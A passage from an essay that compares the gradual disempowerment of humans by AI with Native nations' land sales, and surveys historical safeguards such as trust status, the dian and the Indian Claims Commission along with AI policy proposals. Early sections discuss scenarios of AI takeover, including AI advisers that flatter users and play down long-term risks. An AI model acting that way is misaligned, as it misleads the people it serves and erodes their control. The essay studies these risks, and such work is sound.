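A slow loss leaves time to respond, and Davidson would put off much of the work until the problem is easier to see. Jedlička complains that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers, because they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out the resistance that could slow it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have since gone on strike over AI. Highly skilled workers who lose their jobs may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

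Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Native nations also resisted, through war, petitions and lawsuits, but timing was a large part of their difficulty. They had already ceded most of Ohio by the time Tecumseh called for joint consent to sales. *Position* similarly says that governments must pass taxes on AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens.

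Duvenaud expects politicians to promise to protect jobs and then find that competition with other countries prevents them from doing so. If 30 or 40 percent of people had no work and plenty of time to protest, he thinks governments would restrict protest to survive. Wiblin noticed a tension here, because people would lose their political power partly by becoming such effective activists. A government might also give the protesters what they want.

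Davidson tried to build the strongest case for disempowerment and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his version, people come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the long-term risks. Those who want honest advice and invest carefully keep their wealth, but become a shrinking minority. People would then fail to act because they didn't want to know the truth, even though AI advisers would have told them.

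### A decline that might not be bad

Matthew Barnett, who hopes that people and AI systems will strike bargains, accepts that humanity's share of wealth and power may become very small. He argues in a forum essay that this need not be bad if it happens peacefully, meaning that people keep their legal rights and don't become poor. Individual aristocrats often did well out of industry while their class declined, and most other people gained. If AI systems develop rich minds and preferences, he doesn't think their not being biological is a reason to deny them freedoms that we give to our grown-up children.

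One critic asked whether this meant surrendering in advance to whoever takes over, and jokingly asked for all of Barnett's belongings. The serious worry was that the new rulers might not care about people in return. Another critic asked what "peacefully and lawfully" would mean once people had lost most of their power. Barnett replied that every individual is already helpless against the rest of society, yet laws protect them. Guive Assadi's argument about property rights would support him, as long as AI systems fear that their own property could be taken next. But the reply prompted the further question of how laws could bind superintelligent AI systems, when chimpanzees could never have set up a law to keep humans out of their habitat.

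Duvenaud's answer to Wiblin doesn't depend on how valuable AI minds are. People who are still in charge can choose a future full of such minds if it would be wonderful, but if competition decides, the result may be one that nobody would have chosen.

Few of the land cases were peaceful by Barnett's definition, so they don't refute his moral view, but they do raise a practical problem. A nation that sold a valley during peacetime could not know whether the peace would last, and by the time it broke down, the nation had less to bargain with. Barnett's hope therefore depends on people keeping enough power to enforce their rights after their share has shrunk, which is close to what Richard Ngo means by autonomy.

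### Where the land cases differ

Much of the loss in the land cases came from epidemics, the steady arrival of settlers and the threat of war, which had little to do with foresight. No comparable disaster is forcing people to sell to AI systems. Mass unemployment could make people less able to refuse a bad deal, but a household that has lost its wages can still call the police and vote.

Humans trading with AI are in almost the reverse of the legal position Native nations were in when they sold land. Native nations had no vote in the legislatures that decided who could buy their land, and Georgia barred Indians from testifying against white people. Today people write the laws, and AI systems can't own property or sue. This advantage could shrink if legislators come to rely on AI systems to draft and explain laws, as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

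Competition between buyers could protect sellers even more than good advice. In the earlier forest example, rival bidders would push up the price even if the sellers didn't know what the forest was worth to any of them. American law kept rival bidders away, but nothing similar stops several AI companies, or several people with AI representatives, from bidding for the same field. Sellers would lose this protection if one company got far ahead of the others or if the bidding systems learned to keep their bids low.

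Other differences make the AI case worse. A colonial government needed decades to fill a valley with settlers, while a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power. Speed matters when what one seller can get depends on what the others do. The ten households would get much less from a buyer who approached them all at once if each expected the others to sell. Copies of an AI system could approach every household in a county in an afternoon. But the households' own agents could confer that same afternoon and agree to refuse, if the households had told them to.

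The gap may also be between people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI agents. A farmer would then lose to a property company with a better AI system, and the company's owners would keep the gain. This would be a familiar kind of inequality, and other voters could tax the gain. The loss would still be serious for the farmer, and the company could spend some of the gain on lobbying against the tax.

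### Cases that ended badly

Mowshowitz asks readers to recall how similar encounters between unequal groups of humans, or between humans and other species, turned out for the weaker side. His answer is "Not well." But people remember the encounters that ended in disaster, which biases the test.

Studying only the communities that sold land and lost their independence cannot show whether a buyer's better foresight made that loss more likely. Suppose a historian finds 30 such communities, and the buyer had better foresight in 27 of them. Suppose also that 70 other communities sold land and stayed independent. If the buyer had better foresight in 63 of those 70, then sellers lost their independence in 30 percent of the cases where the buyer had better foresight (27 of 90) and in 30 percent of the cases where the buyer did not (3 of 10), so foresight made no difference. If the buyer had better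 foresight in only 21 of the 70, the rates would be 56 percent (27 of 48) and 6 percent (3 of 52), and selling to a buyer with better foresight would look very dangerous.

Many sales ended less badly. France sold its claim to Louisiana and remained a great power. Developers often know more than the farmers they buy from, and the farmers go on voting and running for office. Unequal foresight alone clearly does not disempower a seller. But these sellers sold only a small share of what their country owned, or a distant colony, and they kept a government that answered to them or fought for them. We can therefore infer little from these sales about what would happen if most people sold most of what they had.

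Native communities that held on to land make a closer comparison. Most of those in Michigan, for example, avoided removal. A fair sample would also include nations that refused to sell. They are harder to count because a refusal left no deed. Also, if a nation refused and then lost its land in a war, historians record the loss as a conquest.

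## Safeguards for the weaker party, and their costs

Some of the communities that kept their land were forbidden by law to sell it. Other rules let sellers buy land back, take a share of its later rise in value, or ask a tribunal to raise the price long afterwards. All of these helped some sellers, but they also had drawbacks, many of them for the people who needed protecting.

### Land held in trust

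A restraint on alienation is a rule that forbids or limits an owner's sale of property. The main one for Native land in the United States is federal trust status, which has kept land with owners who did not know what it might later be worth. It also makes it hard for the owners to borrow and leaves them dependent on the government, which holds legal title as trustee and must approve any sale.

As trustee, the federal government also collected the money that ranchers, loggers and oil companies paid to use trust land, and had to pass it on to the owners. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a banker who had grown up on the Blackfeet Reservation in Montana, sued on behalf of the individual owners, who held about 11 million acres according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Indian Trust Fund Litigation* (2012). The government conceded that it did not know how many accounts it was running or how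 much each should contain. The court found that "no real accounting, historical or otherwise, has ever been done", according to Trahant's *Obama administration optimistic on trust reform*. As late as 1995 the Interior Department testified that it was destroying records that could have helped reconcile the accounts.

The department's figures showed that only 77 percent of the money it had collected reached individual accounts, though some of the rest belonged to tribes or other recipients. The plaintiffs claimed a shortfall of $3.6 billion over 122 years, plus about $43.4 billion for the benefit the government had gained from using the money. In 2008 a judge rejected their model as inconsistent and awarded $455.6 million, which was also a statistical estimate. An appeals court overturned the award. Congress had been told that a full accounting could cost more than $6 billion.

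The two sides settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion. Account holders got $1.4 billion, and the rest was for buying up land that inheritance had split among many owners. The plaintiffs had turned down $7 billion two years earlier, according to JURIST's *Obama administration announces $3.4 billion Indian Trust settlement* (2009). Cobell said the settlement was significantly less than the plaintiffs were owed, but that more of them were dying every year.

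Cobell identified the underlying problem when she said "we can't fire them" (quoted in Berger, *Elouise Cobell*). The owners of trust land had never chosen their trustee and could not leave, whereas a landowner who suspects an ordinary agent of losing the rent can hire another.

The money for split land funded a gentler safeguard. From 2012 to 2022 the government offered to buy small shares in trust land at market value and transfer them to the owners' tribes. The Department of the Interior's *Ten Years of Restoring Land and Building Trust* (2023) reports that the programme paid $1.69 billion to more than 123,000 people, for shares equivalent to 2.97 million acres. Members could sell without their nation losing the land, much as the ten households could have kept their neighbourhood together by buying out whoever wanted to leave. But this took a great deal of outside money, and about 2.4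 million shares remained when the programme ended. The department predicted that without further efforts the land would be more divided within 15 years than it was before the programme.

### Limits that villages set for themselves

The US government imposed trust status on Native owners' land, but farming communities elsewhere have limited sales through their own customs. Zhang (2017), in *Moral Economies in Early Modern Land Markets*, describes two such customs in China before 1949. Many villages required a seller to offer land to relatives, or sometimes to other villagers, before approaching outsiders. Most also recognised a conditional sale called a *dian*, in which a family sold its land but could recover it by repaying the price, even decades later.

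The *dian* protects a seller who cannot predict what the land will be worth. Suppose a family sells a field for 150 on these terms, and a railway then raises its value to 10,000. The family can redeem the field for 150 and keep the gain, even if it never foresaw the railway. It should have little trouble borrowing 150 to redeem land worth so much more.

A buyer who may lose the field at any time has little reason to drain it or build on it. Zhang argues that the custom also discouraged families from selling permanently, so few buyers could put together large farms, which lowered output per worker. Land still changed hands, and surveys from the early twentieth century found that 10 to 30 percent of village land in North China was under a *dian* at any given time. The rule about offering land to relatives probably did even less harm, because in many southern villages most of the likely buyers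 were relatives anyway.

Zhang doubts that these customs came from a belief that selling land was wrong. Poor farmers wanted to be able to recover their land because there were few well-paid jobs for landless people. Wealthier creditors resisted, and the farmers sometimes needed a show of force to make them comply. The customs therefore depended on the weaker party having some local power, which Native nations increasingly lacked in their dealings with the United States.

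A ban can also fail because both sides want to get around it. Japan's Tokugawa shogunate (1603–1867) outlawed permanent land sales. Villagers responded with ten-year mortgages on which the borrower defaulted, leaving the lender with the land. Richer farmers bought much land this way.

### Leases and royalties

An owner who is unsure what land will be worth can also let someone else use it without giving up all of its future value. Suppose a buyer offers 150 to the owner who has not heard about the railway. His land will be worth 10,000 if the line comes and 100 if it does not. The table compares what he would have after ten years under three agreements, ignoring interest and including the value of any land he still owns.

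| Agreement | No railway | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Outright sale for 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Sale for 100 plus a fifth of any rise in the land's value | 100 | 2,080 |
| Ten-year lease at 6 a year | 160 | 10,060 |

On average, the owner does better selling with a share than selling outright if the railway is more than about 2.5 percent likely. Proposing a share can also reveal what the buyer knows. A buyer who is sure that no railway is coming saves 50 by agreeing to share the gain, while one who has seen the railway's map would lose 1,930. If the buyer insists on paying 150 outright, the owner has reason to be suspicious, though an honest buyer might also refuse to share the gain, to avoid a later quarrel over its size.

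The Osage of Oklahoma kept a share of this kind. When Congress divided their reservation in 1906, the nation kept the oil and gas beneath it in common ownership, and each of the 2,229 people on its roll received an equal share of the income. Oil companies bid against one another for leases, so the Osage could profit from the oil without knowing in 1906 how much there was. In 1923 they took in more than $30 million, according to David Grann's history *Killers of the Flower Moon* (2017).

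But courts appointed guardians, usually white men, to manage the income of many Osage, and some of the guardians stole it. Other people murdered Osage to inherit their shares, and in 1925 Congress restricted who could inherit them. The Osage had solved the problem of foresight, but they still needed honest courts and police to protect them and their income.

A lease can fail to protect the landowner if it lasts too long. Tenants who build houses want decades of security, and in 1892 much of Salamanca, a city on Seneca land in western New York, came under 99-year leases. The rent for a house lot was often only a few dollars a year and stayed the same while prices rose. The Seneca still owned the land, but for most of a century they received almost nothing for it. When the leases ran out in 1991, the nation could charge market rents, and the federal and state governments had agreed to pay $60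 million to compensate for the low rents of the past.

Yearly payments for ceded land had the same weakness. Lee notes that the United States still pays the Pawnee $30,000 a year for about 10 million acres they gave up in 1857. A fixed payment protects the seller from spending everything at once, but it gives them no share of the land's growth in value, and inflation erodes most of its worth.

### The Indian Claims Commission

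Correcting an underpayment afterward requires no foresight from the seller, but someone has to decide what the land was worth. From 1946 to 1978, the Indian Claims Commission did this for Native nations that had been paid too little. Before 1946, a nation needed its own act of Congress to sue. Almost 200 claims had reached the Court of Claims by then, and only 29 had won awards, according to the Commission's *Final Report*.

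The Indian Claims Commission could revise a treaty because of fraud, threats, mistake or an "unconscionable" price, which the Court of Claims defined in 1956 as one so low that it "shocks the conscience". A nation first had to prove its claim to the tract, which the Quapaw could not do for their 1818 cession. Appraisers for both sides then estimated the tract's market value on the date of the treaty. If the nation won, it received the difference between that value and what the government had paid, less some of what the government had since spent on the nation.

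Many cases were easy to decide because the price was far below the land's value. The Delaware sold 960,000 acres for $10,000 in 1854, when the land was worth $617,980, according to the Court of Claims. The Ottawa and Chippewa ceded about 13.5 million acres in Michigan in 1836. The Indian Claims Commission valued that land at $12.1 million, more than seven times what the treaty had promised.

The Nez Perce of Idaho had a harder case. In the 1890s they ceded 549,559 acres of their reservation for $2.97 an acre. Their appraiser valued the land at $11.89 an acre, and the government's valued it at $1.29. The Commission thought it was worth at most $4 an acre and that paying three-quarters of a fair price was not shocking. In *Nez Perce Tribe of Indians v. United States* (1966), the Court of Claims ruled that the land was worth at least $4 an acre and that a shortfall of at least $566,000 was unconscionable.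 The judges admitted that their allowances for the land's size and remoteness were "the roughest form of estimating".

The judges also estimated that the missing money would have earned about $200,000 in interest in the nation's trust fund, and treated this as further evidence that the price was unfair. But they refused to award interest, because the agreement had promised it only on a fixed sum. Compounded at the fund's rate of 5 percent, $566,000 would have grown to about $19 million by 1966.

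Courts usually awarded no interest on these claims. They added it only if the government had taken land in breach of the Constitution, and most cessions did not count as such takings. Government lawyers warned that interest on all the claims could run into billions of dollars. Without interest, underpaying in 1850 and correcting the price in 1960 was much cheaper for the government than paying a fair price at the start.

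Valuing land at the date of the treaty also did little to correct for unequal foresight. If the buyer alone knew that a railway was coming, the market value on the day of the sale would still be about 100. The Commission would have considered a price of 150 generous, even though the buyer was about to make 9,850. The method could correct prices that were low by the standards of the time, as many were, but it let a buyer who foresaw more than the rest of the market keep the gain.

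By the time it closed, the Commission had decided 342 claims in favour of Native nations, dismissed 204, and awarded about $818 million. With the cases it passed on to other courts, the total reached about $3.5 billion by 2006. Lee quotes the Justice Department as saying this was only "a fraction" of what the tribes had claimed.

The Commission could award only money, because other people had lived on most of the land for generations. Congress wanted to end the disputes for good, so accepting an award barred any further claim. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award to the Sioux of more than $100 million for the Black Hills of South Dakota, including interest because the government had taken the land unlawfully. The Sioux want the land back and have refused the money, which has grown to well over $1 billion.

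### New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal

New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal can help Maori recover land, though not as much as many claimants would like. Parliament created it in 1975 to examine breaches of the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi between Maori and the British Crown, and in 1985 let it hear claims going back to the signing. It mostly makes recommendations, which the government may reject. It can order the return of some former Crown land, but it may not recommend taking land from private owners. Most claims end in a negotiated settlement, which can include land, money and an apology.

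Between 1844 and 1864 the Crown bought about 34.5 million acres of the South Island from the Ngai Tahu for £14,750. The Tribunal's 1991 report on these purchases considered more than whether the price was fair, and gave great weight to the Crown's failure to leave the sellers enough land for their needs. Whether sellers keep enough land comes closer to measuring disempowerment than a comparison of prices does.

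The Ngai Tahu settled with the Crown in 1998 for NZ$170 million and the first chance to buy certain land whenever the Crown sold it. The Crown also made an unusual promise to them and to Waikato-Tainui, another tribe that settled early. If the value of all settlements passed NZ$1 billion in 1994 dollars, both tribes would receive further payments to preserve their share of the total. This let them settle early without fearing that later claimants would get much more. Several of the Wisconsin landowners who sold early would have benefited from a similar clause. However, the NZ$170 million paid to the Ngai Tahu was still far less than the land was worth, and the settlement was final.

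### Proposals for AI

Few of these remedies have a close counterpart in AI policy so far. After its Project Deal experiment, Anthropic wrote that legal frameworks for AI models that make deals on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". However, there are proposals for several parts of such a framework.

One safeguard is disclosure. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues propose identifiers for AI agents and certificates of their properties. An owner could then find out which model was bargaining for the buyer and which for her. This would have helped the people in Project Deal who had the weaker model and did not seem to notice. Disclosure resembles the public meeting that Britain required for land purchases from 1763, which made some frauds harder but did not raise prices. Knowing that the buyer has a better negotiator similarly helps only an owner who can hire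 a better one or refuse the deal.

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, and Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab have worked since 2025 on "loyal agents", AI representatives that would owe their users a duty of loyalty, as lawyers do to their clients. The closest historical parallel is the federal trust. The Cobell case suggests that the duty alone is not enough, because the government owed the landowners a legal duty throughout the years in which it lost track of their money. A duty of loyalty for AI representatives would also require records that the user or a court could check, and users would need to be able to switch providers. The provider may also have divided interests if it sells the same model to the other party, which could easily happen when a few companies supply most of the market.

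Even a loyal representative may lack the resources to bargain well. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, suggests giving every user's agent the same starting amount of a special currency, so that the agents begin with equal bargaining power. Native nations also needed resources to bring their claims, because they could not win without historians and appraisers. From 1954 to 1962 the Justice Department spent $2.5 million on expert witnesses. Congress did not set up a fund to lend tribes money for their own experts until 1963, 17 years after creating the Commission. The fund started with $900,000, and by July 1966 tribes had borrowed all of it and applied for half as much again. Equal budgets for AI agents would have to come much earlier in the process, and they would not help much if only large buyers could use the best models.

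Chan and colleagues also propose ways to undo an agent's actions, such as reversing a payment after an error or a fraud. This is a little like the *dian*, but the period for reversal would probably be days, while a seller might take ten years to recognise a mistake about the future. A longer period would make buyers less willing to build, and if a buyer had resold the asset, reversing the original sale would mean taking it from the new owner. Nobody seems to have proposed barring people from selling certain assets to buyers with much better AI, or giving sellers a long-term right to buy those assets back.

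The Ohio bill that would stop AI systems from owning property limits who may buy, as the American rule of 1790 did. It would lower prices less than that rule did, because people and companies could still bid with the help of AI representatives. But that help could also give them better foresight than the seller, and the bill would not protect the seller from this.

Public funds that owned part of the AI industry would work roughly like royalties. In October 2025, Anthropic published a list of policy ideas from economists that included national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Such a fund would give people a share of gains that nobody can yet predict, although someone who sold a field too cheaply would get no more than anyone else. Like the landowners' trust accounts, it would put officials in control of a lot of money. Voters could at least replace those officials, as long as their votes still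 had real influence.

No one seems to have proposed an AI counterpart to the Indian Claims Commission, which could reopen a whole class of old bargains. Such a body might have better evidence, because AI systems can keep complete logs of what they offered and why. A log showing that the buyer's system had forecast a value of 10,000 when it offered 150 would reveal the unequal foresight that a market valuation misses. But buyers would then have a reason to delete their logs, unless the law forbade it.
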